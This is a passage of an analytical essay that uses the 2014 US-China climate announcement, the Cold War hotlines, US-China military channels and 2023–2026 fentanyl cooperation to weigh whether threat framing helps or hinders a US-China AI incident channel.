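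Under a limit on military AI, *r* could be the loss of a war, so each side would want proof that the other was complying. Rival-threat framing works by raising leaders' estimates of *r*. In 2014 neither government was giving up a weapon or a military advantage, so there was less to exaggerate.

The announcement did involve some competitive loss, though, and Obama's opponents attacked him for it. The Global Energy Institute, an industry lobby group, accused him of throwing away America's "energy edge" and putting the country at a competitive disadvantage. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called the announcement the most one-sided deal since the sale of Manhattan for $24. These attacks could not stop the announcement, because the negotiators had kept it secret for nine months and it needed no vote in Congress. A president can agree to an AI dialogue or an incident channel in the same way,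 so domestic criticism need not prevent those either.

### How far the targets went beyond existing trends

If China's emissions were going to peak in 2030 anyway, the agreement required little of China, and there is little reason to credit friendlier framing for it. Analysts disagreed at the time about whether they would. Lynn Price of Berkeley Lab, an American research laboratory, called the date relatively ambitious, because studies that assumed no new policies projected a peak between 2038 and 2040, at 12 to 15 billion tonnes a year. C2ES's *US-China climate goals go well beyond business as usual* also projected no peak before 2040 without extra effort.

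The Global Energy Institute, which opposed the deal, replied that the pledge *was* business as usual. It cited two outside forecasts. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) central forecast had emissions peaking shortly after 2030 at a little over 10 billion tonnes, and ExxonMobil expected a peak in 2025. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as existing policy. The IEA's central forecast allowed for measures governments had announced but not yet carried out, and a baseline that leaves those out makes the same target look more ambitious.

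Chinese think tanks had told their government that emissions could peak between 2025 and 2035, or in 2040 without special measures. The government chose a date in the middle of the 2025–2035 range. The target soon looked easier than it had to Price, because Carbon Brief found that China's emissions and coal use had already stalled in 2014. The IEA now expects China's emissions to peak before 2030, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026).

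Studies that Berkeley Lab reviewed found that China could reach its 20 per cent energy goal if existing efforts continued. Even so, the goal required 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of new capacity from sources such as nuclear, wind and solar, close to the entire generating capacity of the United States, according to the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*.

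The American target was more demanding. It required the country to cut emissions by 2.3 to 2.8 per cent a year after 2020, up from 1.2 per cent. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Does this look like a breakthrough?* described the target as essentially the same as the Clean Power Plan, but that plan covered only power plants. The World Resources Institute's *The China-U.S. Climate Agreement* found that meeting the target would require additional measures.

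Both countries also had to prepare targets for Paris, so without the joint announcement they would probably have published similar figures some months later. China might have kept its energy goal internal for longer, and the United States might have aimed slightly lower. The announcement's main effect was on other countries, which had often cited the two largest emitters' inaction as a reason to wait.

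### The language of danger

American officials were already describing climate change in security terms. The Pentagon's 2014 strategy review called its effects "threat multipliers". During the trip to Asia when he raised the joint announcement with Xi, Kerry called climate change perhaps the world's "most fearsome weapon of mass destruction". In the announcement, both governments called it "one of the greatest threats facing humanity" and added that tackling it would strengthen national and international security.

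On the strict definition, this was at most a securitizing move, because Obama relied on ordinary environmental law rather than extraordinary measures. It also clearly framed climate change as a shared danger, since even Kerry, who called it a weapon, did not attribute it to any country. The case therefore refutes the claim that all talk of threats prevents agreement. More careful critics would predict this result, because two distrustful governments described a danger as common to both and then agreed to act on it.

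Framing alone does not explain why the United States and China found it easier to agree on climate than on AI, because the problems themselves also differ. Officials found it natural to call climate change a shared danger partly because no country can aim a warmer atmosphere at its rival, and that same fact made the agreement easier to reach. An AI system that finds flaws in software can endanger its makers and also help them attack someone else. AI can therefore plausibly be framed as either a shared danger or a threat from a rival, and an agreement is harder to reach.

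The summit may also be a confounder. Goodell reports that Xi's government wanted something big to announce in Beijing. China Daily's *China, US promise to reduce emissions* (2014) shows in its list of related stories that the two sides also agreed there to reduce the risk of military accidents. Their armed forces certainly saw each other as threats, so a shared wish for results may have contributed to both agreements.

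Comparing the 2009 Copenhagen talks with the 2014 Beijing announcement avoids some of these difficulties, because both concerned climate change and Obama regarded it as a danger throughout. In 2009 the two countries argued over outside review and the division between developed and developing countries. In 2014 they left verification out of the text and let each government choose its own target. These changes in the terms explain the later success better than any change in American language, though growing anger in China about smog also helped.

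Stern's account gives the critics some support. At their first meeting, in March 2009, he suggested to Xie that climate could become a "positive pillar" of a difficult relationship. In NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (I)*, Stern recalled that Xi had similarly called it a "bright spot" when speaking to Obama in Paris in 2015. Stern had tried to change how China saw cooperation, and he believed that it had worked. But he also estimated that he had met Xie more than a hundred times, and it is hard to separate the effect of his words from the effect of the trust those meetings built.

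### From Paris to 2026

Stern considers the joint announcement the most important single event on the way to the Paris Agreement of December 2015. He says in NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (II)* that it gave other governments confidence that a deal was possible, and that more than 180 countries had put forward targets by the time the conference opened. A declaration with no legal force can evidently matter a great deal if others act on it, though this one's effect on the United States and China was less secure.

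Donald Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. In 2012 he had written that global warming was a concept "created by and for the Chinese" to make American manufacturing uncompetitive, and in his 2017 speech he complained that the agreement let China do "whatever they want" for 13 years. This is the critics' best evidence from the climate case, because it shows a president using a rival's supposed advantage to justify abandoning cooperation. But he also doubted that global warming was a danger, and that doubt alone would have been reason enough to leave.

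High-level climate cooperation largely stopped for four years. After Joe Biden's election, Xi brought Xie out of retirement to negotiate with Kerry, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Kerry and Xie exit roles that defined generation of climate action* (2024). They issued a joint declaration at the 2021 Glasgow conference, but relations were so poor that they announced it separately, as Legal Planet's *Making Sense of the US-China Joint Glasgow Declaration* (2021) noted.

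In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and China suspended climate talks with the United States along with several other channels. Neither government had started describing climate change as a weapon the other could use. Describing it as a shared danger therefore did not protect the talks from an unrelated dispute. It may even have made them a tempting target, since China could punish the United States by withholding something the Biden administration was known to value.

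The suspension ended after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November. Kerry and Xie then negotiated another statement at Sunnylands, which the United States and China (2023) released on 14 November 2023. Stern thought the most important part of the statement was on methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, but a year later he did not think China had done enough about methane.

The next day at Woodside, Biden and Xi promised only to discuss AI. The general state of relations cannot explain why the climate statement was so much more detailed. Framing the problem as a shared danger might explain it, but so might the military value of AI. Climate negotiators also had more than a decade of practice and earlier texts to build on, while the AI delegations had not yet met.

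Trump withdrew the United States from the Paris Agreement again after returning to office. The withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, and the country is due to leave the underlying UN climate convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) reports that the United States has also abandoned its latest pledge to cut emissions. China has stayed in the agreement, and its targets never formally depended on US actions. The loose structure that Goldsmith criticised let the United States leave easily, but it also meant that China had no reason to drop its own plans in response.

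This November's UN climate conference in Turkey ended without an overall agreement, but US–China rivalry had little to do with it. According to Global Times' *Chinese environmental official expresses 'deep disappointment' as COP31 ends without major deal* (2026), the European Union and Pacific islands objected that the text did not mention fossil fuels, and poorer countries wanted money. A few days earlier in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had agreed to increase the supply of refined oil products.

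In 2026, Trump and Xi reached three understandings about AI amid constant talk of a race, but no comparable agreement on cutting emissions. Trump wants some protection against AI accidents and does not want limits on fossil fuels, so this contrast does not mean that race talk helps. It does show that describing a problem as a shared danger achieves little with a leader who does not believe in the danger.

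## What do the Cold War hotlines show?

Unlike climate change, the danger behind the Cold War hotlines came from weapons the United States and the Soviet Union had aimed at each other. According to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), their first bilateral arms control agreement was a memorandum of 20 June 1963 that set up a direct line between their leaders. They signed it eight months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. If fear helped produce that agreement, threat narratives do not always make agreements less likely.

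### From proposal to teletype

The idea of a hotline had been raised without success as early as 1958, and *Hot Line Agreements*, a treaty history from the Federation of American Scientists, traces it through the disarmament talks of 1962. In April the United States included "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in its draft disarmament treaty, and in July the Soviet Union added a similar proposal to its own draft. Both governments were therefore formally asking for much the same thing three months before the Cuban missile crisis. But Moscow would not separate its proposal from the rest of its programme for general disarmament, on which the two sides were far apart.

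During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels. One of Khrushchev's messages took more than 12 hours to process, according to *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013). At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow intended.

On 12 December the United States gave the 18-nation disarmament committee in Geneva a paper on preventing war by accident. It listed a direct communications link between leaders among several measures that governments could adopt separately. The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963, which surprised US officials. The two sides signed an agreement eleven weeks later, and the line opened on 30 August.

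The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) requires each government to keep its end of the line working and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. It does not require either leader to send or answer messages. On the scale used for AI agreements, it therefore falls a little short of the second level, incident notification.

The hotline connected teletype machines, which print typed messages sent from a distance, rather than the red telephones usually shown in films. A cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated, which prevented mishearing and gave leaders some time to think. TIME's *Untangling the Hot Line* reported that static and bad weather had occasionally put the line out of action.

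### Reassurance and threats

Washington and Moscow first used the line in a crisis in June 1967, when they backed opposite sides in the Arab–Israeli war. They exchanged 20 messages while trying to arrange a ceasefire. According to FAS, the United States used the line to prevent the Soviet Union from misunderstanding American fleet movements in the Mediterranean, and both governments used it again during the 1973 Arab–Israeli war.

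Miller gives a less favorable account of the hotline's use in 1967. Neither side used it in the weeks before the war. On 10 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action unless Israel stopped within hours, warning of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe". President Lyndon Johnson responded by ordering the American fleet closer to Syria, so a hotline message provoked one fleet movement even though the line was also used to explain others. Henry Kissinger later wrote that he had used it "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow during the India–Pakistan war of 1971.

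The hotline's speed also caused problems. Miller cites a study by Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon, which found that leaders in 1967 overlooked the results of an important meeting between diplomats because reports arrived more slowly than hotline messages.

The two governments kept improving the line anyway. In September 1971 they agreed to add two satellite circuits, one American and one Soviet. The *Annex to the Agreement* kept the original circuits running until the new ones worked, which took until 1978. That same day in 1971, they signed a separate agreement on nuclear accidents. It named some situations in which they would use the line and provided for notice of activities the other side might misread, such as missile launches. This was full incident notification, and it came eight years after the line was set up.

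In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union added the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow staffed around the clock. The centers handled the routine notices that arms control treaties required, so officials below the heads of government were in regular contact. The strategist Thomas Schelling, who had promoted the original hotline, had complained in 1984 that too little had followed it.

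### Fear of the rival or fear of an accident?

The hotlines can be read as support for threat narratives, because American and Soviet leaders described each other's countries as mortal threats and still signed an agreement. Hostile language about a rival evidently does not rule out an agreement, at least when neither side has to give up a weapon.

It is less clear that hostile language helped. Both governments had feared each other since the 1940s without setting up a hotline. In July 1962 the proposed hotline was still tied to two disarmament plans, and in April 1963 Moscow accepted it separately. The rivalry was not new in that period, but both leaders had newly seen how easily they could lose control of events. The American paper of December 1962 was about accidents, miscalculation and failed communication. On the day of the signing, Kennedy (1963) also used this shared-danger framing,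 calling the link a first step to reduce the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation".

Still, the two fears cannot be fully separated. An accident was dangerous only because a hostile and heavily armed rival might mistake it for an attack. American officials did not worry that Britain's nuclear bombers would start a war through a misunderstanding. Fear of the rival helped make the shared danger frightening, but the agreement addressed the part of the danger that both sides wanted to reduce. This fits Sears's account of when great powers unite, provided that the account requires the common threat to outweigh fear of the rival only on one narrow subject rather than across the whole relationship.

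Moscow accepted the hotline two months before Kennedy's speech at American University on 10 June 1963. The speech therefore cannot have caused the Soviet decision, though a critic of race talk might credit its friendlier language. In it, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude towards the Soviet Union and spoke of a "mutually deep interest" in avoiding war. He gave the speech ten days before the signing, and it may have helped to win support for the agreement at home.

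A general easing of relations is a more serious rival explanation. The two governments signed the hotline agreement in the calmer months after the crisis, and in August they also signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Perhaps Khrushchev wanted better relations for reasons unrelated to the crisis, and the hotline was an easy place to start. American officials attributed his acceptance to the crisis, according to a memoir by Mason Willrich, who had drafted the instructions for the American negotiators. But Soviet papers would be better evidence of his motives, since American officials had also been confident, and apparently wrong, about why he sent the missiles to Cuba.

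### Would the line have come without the crisis?

Imagining 1963 without the Cuban missile crisis requires changing only Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba. The rivalry, the weapons and both draft treaties stay the same.

Both governments already wanted better communications, so they might well have agreed on a hotline eventually. But the proposal was part of their disarmament plans, and before October 1962 neither side had managed to separate it from them. Without the crisis, it could have remained there for years. Another scare, perhaps over Berlin, might also have had the same effect later, just as Bundy thought another incident could have taken the place of the attack at Pleiku.

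Other hotlines offer a rough comparison. Moscow set up links with France in 1966 and Britain in 1967 without having come close to war with either. The United States and India set one up in 2015 to mark their good relations. *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy*, a study from the Dutch institute Clingendael, argues that governments have increasingly valued hotlines for their prestige rather than their use in a crisis. So governments can set up a hotline without a crisis. But these later governments were copying an existing model, which wasn't available when the first hotline was set up.

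Most plausibly, the crisis brought the hotline forward by an unknown number of years. This is the critics' "later or weaker" claim in reverse. It suggests a frightening event can speed up an agreement that both sides already partly want, as the AI incidents of summer 2026 may have done for the AI channel. The case gives little reason to think frightening speeches would do the same.

### Washington and Beijing

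The United States and China had no equivalent of the missile crisis, and they took much longer to set up a hotline. In March 1971, before Kissinger's secret visit to Beijing, a member of the White House national security staff suggested one and argued that the Chinese "could easily accept this proposal". The two governments set up a leaders' link 27 years later, in April 1998. China's defence ministry resisted a military hotline until 2007, and the two militaries got one in 2008.

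On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. The two militaries had no hotline then, but the presidents had had one for three years. American officials who telephoned their Chinese counterparts in the first hours got no answer. A September 2026 commentary on the Taiwanese site yam News blames the lack of a rapid channel for prolonging the crisis, but more equipment would not have got those calls answered.

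China has also closed channels deliberately. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled calls between regional commanders and two sets of regular military talks, as well as the climate talks. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart the same day, but China refused.

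At Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts and promised AI talks. Austin spoke to the new Chinese defence minister the following April (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*). That November, the minister declined to meet him, the first such breakdown in a year (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*). China refused the meeting in the same week that it agreed to a declaration about catastrophic risk, the Lima agreement on nuclear weapons and AI.

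Contacts have recovered under Trump. The two countries held no official AI talks in 2025, but their defence chiefs met in Kuala Lumpur that October and agreed to maintain direct channels. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reported that the militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) attributes that promise to China's foreign ministry and calls the ministry's statement light on details. The American list of results did not mention the memorandum, according to yam News.

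Officials then discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The American account, in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), mentions "additional channels" but no signature. The Chinese defence ministry's statement, in Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), does not mention a signature either. In mid-November the Russian magazine Profile relayed a South China Morning Post report that work on the memorandum was slow because of divisions inside the American administration.

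If that report is right, American officials are now delaying a text that China says it wants to sign, after two decades in which Washington asked for communication channels and Beijing hesitated. The report does not explain the divisions. They could involve fear of looking soft on China, which would support the critics' argument, or objections to particular terms, which would not.

Older arrangements continue in the meantime. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that the two militaries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review their existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air. China had cancelled this series of meetings in 2022.

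### A seat belt for a speeding driver

Beijing is reluctant partly on principle. Chinese officials have compared crisis channels to a seat belt for a speeding driver. If a hotline makes a collision less likely to end in war, American commanders may feel free to come closer to China or to come more often. American ships and aircraft operate close to China, while Chinese ones rarely operate close to the United States. In Singapore in June 2023, the Chinese defence minister, Li Shangfu, said that the best way to prevent accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

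To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 close encounters a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious crisis, for a total risk of about 1 per cent. A good hotline halves the chance per encounter, which cuts the total to 0.5 per cent. If the United States then doubles its patrols, the risk returns to 1 per cent and China has to put up with twice as many patrols. A smaller increase could leave both countries safer than before, but China might still prefer fewer patrols and no hotline.

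The reasoning is coherent, but there is little evidence that American forces behave this way. If they did, they would presumably have held back between August 2022 and late 2023, when China had closed most channels, but American patrols near China continued throughout. China has also agreed to hotlines with South Korea, Vietnam, Japan and others, so it does not reject hotlines in general. It may object mainly to what American forces do near its coast and see silence as an easy way to protest, much as it did with the climate talks.

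Each of these refusals followed a specific event, such as a collision, a visit to Taiwan or the destruction of a balloon, and race talk is not an obvious cause of any of them. Years of hostile language may have made Chinese leaders quicker to take offence, but Soviet leaders heard plenty of it too and still used their hotline in 1967. Tone alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. Soviet leaders had also lived through the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and their forces were more evenly matched with American forces than China's were.

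### What an AI incident channel would need

A hotline limits no weapon and needs no inspectors, which helps to explain why enemies can agree to one. For the same reason, the AI channel of September 2026 is weak evidence that the United States and China could agree on anything harder.

Governments can also agree to a hotline and then fail to build it. China and India had reportedly agreed on one by 2010, but they could not settle the details, and by Miller's account it was still pending a decade later. The AI channel is at a similar stage, since the United States and China were still only planning it in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

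| | Washington and Moscow | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Working line | 1963 | Agreed in principle in 2026 |
| Named situations for using it | 1971 | None published |
| Permanent staffed centres | 1987 | None announced |

The hotline had no thresholds at first either, so the missing thresholds are a less serious problem than they seem. The United States argued in its 1962 paper that it was neither necessary nor desirable to list every situation in advance. But Kennedy and Khrushchev could recognise a nuclear crisis without a definition. An AI incident may begin as a strange entry in a company's logs, and often a company employee, not an official, will have to decide whether it is serious. In 1963 each government controlled its own missiles and could find out what they were doing. An AI channel would need rules requiring companies to report to their own government quickly enough for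 it to warn the other one.

Staffing affects whether people trust a message when it arrives, and lines that carry routine traffic tend to be more familiar to the people who use them. American and Russian officers managing flights over Syria used theirs as often as ten or twelve times a day. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing similarly need a habit of talking about AI before an emergency. The Risk Reduction Centers are a better model for this than a link between presidents, since two technicians can discuss a malfunctioning AI agent without either country's leader having to take a call.

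The hardest part is making governments willing to use the channel. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) report that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity but count mistrust among the obstacles. Suppose a government loses *R* by revealing an incident. If it stays silent, the rival will, with probability *q*, discover the incident and mistake it for an attack, leading to a crisis in which the government loses *M*. Reporting is worthwhile when *qM* is greater than *R*, assuming the rival believes the report.

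Rival-threat framing affects both sides of that comparison. It makes a rival more likely to see an accident as an attack, which raises *q* and gives a government more reason to disclose the accident. It also makes every disclosure seem to help the enemy, which raises *R*, and makes the rival less likely to believe the warning. The Chinese objection to military channels applies here only in part. A hotline between two governments is unlikely to lead a company to release a riskier model, but a military that expects to explain away its mistakes might deploy a riskier weapon.

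## What does the 2023 fentanyl cooperation show?

Cooperating on fentanyl requires more of China than running a hotline, which only involves delivering messages. The United States has asked China to police its chemical companies while accusing it of helping to poison Americans. Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that doctors use as a painkiller and criminals sell as a street drug, and two milligrams can kill. China has much less to fear from fentanyl than from a warming climate or an accidental war, because most known victims live in North America.

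China has still tightened its controls repeatedly. Most of the dates below come from *China's Role in America's Fentanyl Crisis* (Liu, 2026), testimony to Congress by a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations. The last comes from the Associated Press's *China tightens controls on fentanyl-making chemicals shipped to the U.S.* (2026).

| In force from | What China controlled | What was happening between the governments |
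|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2019 | All fentanyl-type drugs, as a class | Trump had asked for it |
| 1 September 2024 | Seven substances, including three fentanyl precursors | Talks had resumed after Woodside |
| 20 July 2025 | Two more precursors | A 20% American "fentanyl tariff" applied |
| November 2025 | Exports of 13 chemicals to North America | Trump and Xi had struck a deal in Busan |
| May 2026 | Three more chemicals on the export list | Trump had just visited Beijing |
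| September 2026 | Two more, making 18 | Xi was about to visit Washington |

### From the 2019 controls to the 2022 suspension

In 2016 and 2017, China was the source of 97 per cent of the high-purity fentanyl that American authorities seized from shipments into the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). China's 2019 rule defined the banned drugs by their chemical structure, so makers could no longer avoid it by selling a slightly different molecule. Direct shipments from China then almost stopped. Mexican cartels now make most of the fentanyl that reaches the United States, using precursor chemicals that come largely from China.

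Cooperation soon faded, and China began to stall in 2020. In May of that year, the US Commerce Department put the Institute of Forensic Science, which belongs to China's Ministry of Public Security, on its Entity List, meaning that American companies needed a special licence to export to it. Reuters reported that the listing was over alleged abuses of Uyghurs and other minorities, not drugs. But the same ministry runs China's drug enforcement, and Beijing asked why it should help an American government that was punishing its police laboratory.

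China officially ended drug cooperation with the United States on 5 August 2022. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists this among eight responses to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, along with ending climate and military talks. Fentanyl was unrelated to Taiwan, but Washington wanted help with it, so Beijing could later ask for something in return for resuming cooperation.

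China was also slow to regulate. UN members put three more fentanyl precursors under international control in March 2022 (Congressional Research Service, *China Primer*, 2023), but China did not control them until September 2024. It did not catch up with the rest of the UN list until 2025. Part of what it later offered the United States was therefore something it already owed every country in the 1988 UN drug convention.

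### The price at Woodside

American pressure grew during 2023. The Justice Department charged three Chinese chemical companies in June, the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese network in October, and Biden put China on the official list of major drug-producing or drug-transit countries.

At the 15 November meeting that also produced the promise of AI talks, Biden and Xi announced that drug cooperation would resume. The next day, in a plain case of issue linkage, the Commerce Department took the forensic institute off the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Removal* (2023) gives no reason for the removal and doesn't mention fentanyl. But *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation* (Ching, 2023) quotes an American statement that called the listing "a barrier to achieving cooperation".

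The removal from the Entity List needed a unanimous vote by a committee that includes the Defense Department, so the Pentagon's representative must have accepted it. In Yu (2023), *US removes Chinese institutions from 'Entity List' over narcotics*, Chinese experts and officials presented it as the United States correcting its own mistake. A letter from Senator Blackburn's office accused the administration of making it a priority to give the Chinese Communist Party "a victory on the world stage". Critics of race talk expect hawkish criticism like this to prevent agreements, but here it came too late to have an effect.

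China delivered some of what Washington wanted. Within days its narcotics commission warned companies about selling chemicals that could end up in drugs. A joint working group met in Beijing on 30 January 2024. According to the White House (2024), senior officials met again that summer and discussed faster controls on precursors. In August China announced the controls, which covered seven substances. In November 2024 the Justice Department charged a company called Hubei Aoks, and China's police told the Americans that they had made arrests and dissolved the company. Liu treats the case as proof that Beijing can act against a particular company, but not that it does so systematically.

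### Tariffs and the Busan bargain

On 1 February 2025 Trump imposed a 10 per cent tariff on all Chinese goods because of fentanyl, and in March he doubled it. In the February order, published in the Federal Register as *Imposing Duties To Address the Synthetic Opioid Supply Chain* (2025), he accused China of "actively sustaining and expanding the business of poisoning our citizens". The State Department had earlier said it had no evidence that the Chinese government deliberately directed drug shipments to the United States.

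This fits the strict definition of securitization much better than Vance's speech about AI did. A president declared a national emergency over a threat from China and used emergency powers to impose a tariff, which the Supreme Court later ruled those powers did not allow. Beijing responded with its own tariffs and paused cooperation on fentanyl, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *China Announces Restrictions on Chemicals After Deal with Trump on Fentanyl Tariffs*. The critics can fairly cite this episode, because threat language justified a measure that interrupted more than a year of cooperation.

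The pause was only partial. In June 2025, with the 20 per cent tariff still in force, China announced controls on two more precursors. It had said in March that it was already working on these controls, and the UN convention required them anyway, so the tariff may have had little influence on the decision.

Trump's order had also promised to remove the tariff once China did enough. He and Xi agreed to a partial cut in Busan in October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists fentanyl beside rare earths (metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics), soybeans, shipping fees and export controls. Trump's order of 4 November, published in the Federal Register as *Modifying Duties Addressing the Synthetic Opioid Supply Chain* (2025), then cut the fentanyl tariff from 20 to 10 per cent "in light of the PRC's commitment".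 That wording explicitly tied a US concession to Chinese cooperation, which the 2023 rule had not done.

The concessions each side made at Busan partly restored what it had earlier taken away. In January 2025 the two governments were cooperating on fentanyl and there was no fentanyl tariff. After Busan, the cooperation resumed and half of the tariff remained. China's licensing rule for 13 chemicals was new, but it was weaker than the White House had claimed. The White House had said China would "stop the shipment" of certain chemicals, but the rule requires a licence rather than banning shipments.

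Six weeks after cutting the tariff, Trump officially designated illicit fentanyl and its main precursors as weapons of mass destruction. Kerry had used that phrase figuratively about climate change, but Trump's order included instructions to the armed forces. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), calls the drug "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic".

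The designation blames cartels and terrorist organisations and does not mention China. Since February, the language about fentanyl had become more alarming, while the language about China in Trump's orders had become milder, so the designation is weaker evidence about rival-threat framing than it first appears. Congress had not softened its language about China. The hearing at which Liu testified in June 2026 was titled "Beijing's Poison Pipeline".

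### Cooperation after the tariff

In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the fentanyl tariff. If China had been cooperating only to get the tariff removed, it would have had no reason to continue after the ruling.

The cooperation on fentanyl continued. The FBI and China's Ministry of Public Security had set up a drug working group in January, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, and the two countries' drug agencies held an intelligence meeting in February. China then extended its export list around each of the year's first two summits. By this time it was probably cooperating for the sake of the wider trade truce. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which gives the results of Xi's September visit, lists drugs between the tariff cuts and the AI dialogue. Unlike the 2025 order, no published text makes one of these conditional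 on another.

The enforcement behind the lists is harder to judge. China's police reported 29 cases and 157 detained suspects between the start of 2025 and May 2026, according to MLex's *China highlights drug crackdown as Trump presses Beijing on fentanyl precursors* (2026). The case that both governments publicised most in September began with an American tip about two Chinese nationals and led to 21 arrests in China. Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026) shows that it concerned chemicals for synthetic cannabinoids, which dealers supplied to inmates of American prisons, rather than fentanyl. In its 2025 drug report, the State Department called Chinese enforcement "uneven and opaque".

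### Did it save lives?

American deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, fell from 72,776 in 2023 to 47,735 in 2024 and, on provisional figures, to 37,393 in 2025. If the Woodside deal caused much of this decline, it was one of the most valuable agreements the two countries have made.

Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) make the best case for a Chinese contribution in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*. They argue that fentanyl became scarce in mid or late 2023, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". Petrova (2026) summarises their evidence in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*. The average purity of powder seized by police fell from about 25 per cent to 11 per cent by the end of 2024, as it would if dealers were stretching a limited supply. Deaths also fell in Canada, where traffickers import precursors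 and make their own fentanyl. A shortage of Chinese chemicals would explain the declines in both countries, whereas a crackdown on Mexican cartels would not explain Canada's.

Drug users on an online fentanyl forum also mentioned a "drought" more often from mid-2023. Vangelov and Reuter, in *Has there been an interruption in fentanyl supply?*, found the word in 18 of 13,682 threads (about 0.1 per cent) from January 2020 to June 2023, and in 143 of 3,993 threads (about 3.6 per cent) from July 2023 to October 2024.

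Axios' *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses* (2026) concluded that diplomatic pressure had worked better than decades of mass arrests. But deaths began to fall and users began to complain in mid-2023, months before Woodside, while China's cooperation was formally suspended, so the deal cannot have started the decline. If the Chinese government did start it, it acted without a deal. Jonathan Caulkins, who co-wrote the study, suggested to the Washington Examiner that something had happened in China, "whether it was official action or otherwise".

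The cooperation agreed at Woodside may still have prolonged the shortage. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) found in 2025 that Chinese suppliers had become wary of selling controlled precursors abroad, and it thought many fentanyl makers in Mexico might be struggling to get them.

Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, tested the purity argument by region and found that it fit the data poorly. Between July 2022 and September 2023, the DEA's figure for purity doubled from 12.8 to 25.8 per cent. Stronger drugs should have killed more people, but the death rate fell by 45 per cent in the Midwest, 20 per cent in the Northeast and 15 per cent in the South. It rose only in the West, by 9 per cent. Purity and deaths fell together over the following year, but so many things were changing in the same direction after the pandemic that overdose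 deaths correlated more strongly with inflation and consumer confidence than with purity. The DEA had also temporarily concentrated on testing large wholesale seizures, which tend to be purer than what users buy.

These findings weaken the purity evidence more than they weaken the case for a shortage, because the forum posts don't depend on the DEA's samples. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* also uses separate data, urine tests from people entering treatment, and its results suggest that the fentanyl in street drugs became weaker.

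Some good explanations for the fall in overdose deaths don't involve China. Fewer people may be using opioids, and *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* cites a model published in 2022, before the Woodside summit, that predicted deaths would peak in 2023. A critique from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal's suggestion that the pandemic killed many of the people at highest risk, leaving fewer who could die afterwards. Wider access to naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, probably helped too. Liu's conclusion that Chinese controls "may have contributed" seems about right, but nobody has a credible estimate of how much.

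### What threat language did to the bargain

A trade of American concessions for Chinese enforcement works if each country values what it gets more than what it gives up. Threat language affects how the United States weighs both. Calling fentanyl a national emergency makes Chinese help more valuable to a president, who can then justify a larger concession, but calling China the poisoner makes any concession look like a reward for bad behaviour. In 2023 and 2025, the first effect was strong enough for a president to make concessions.

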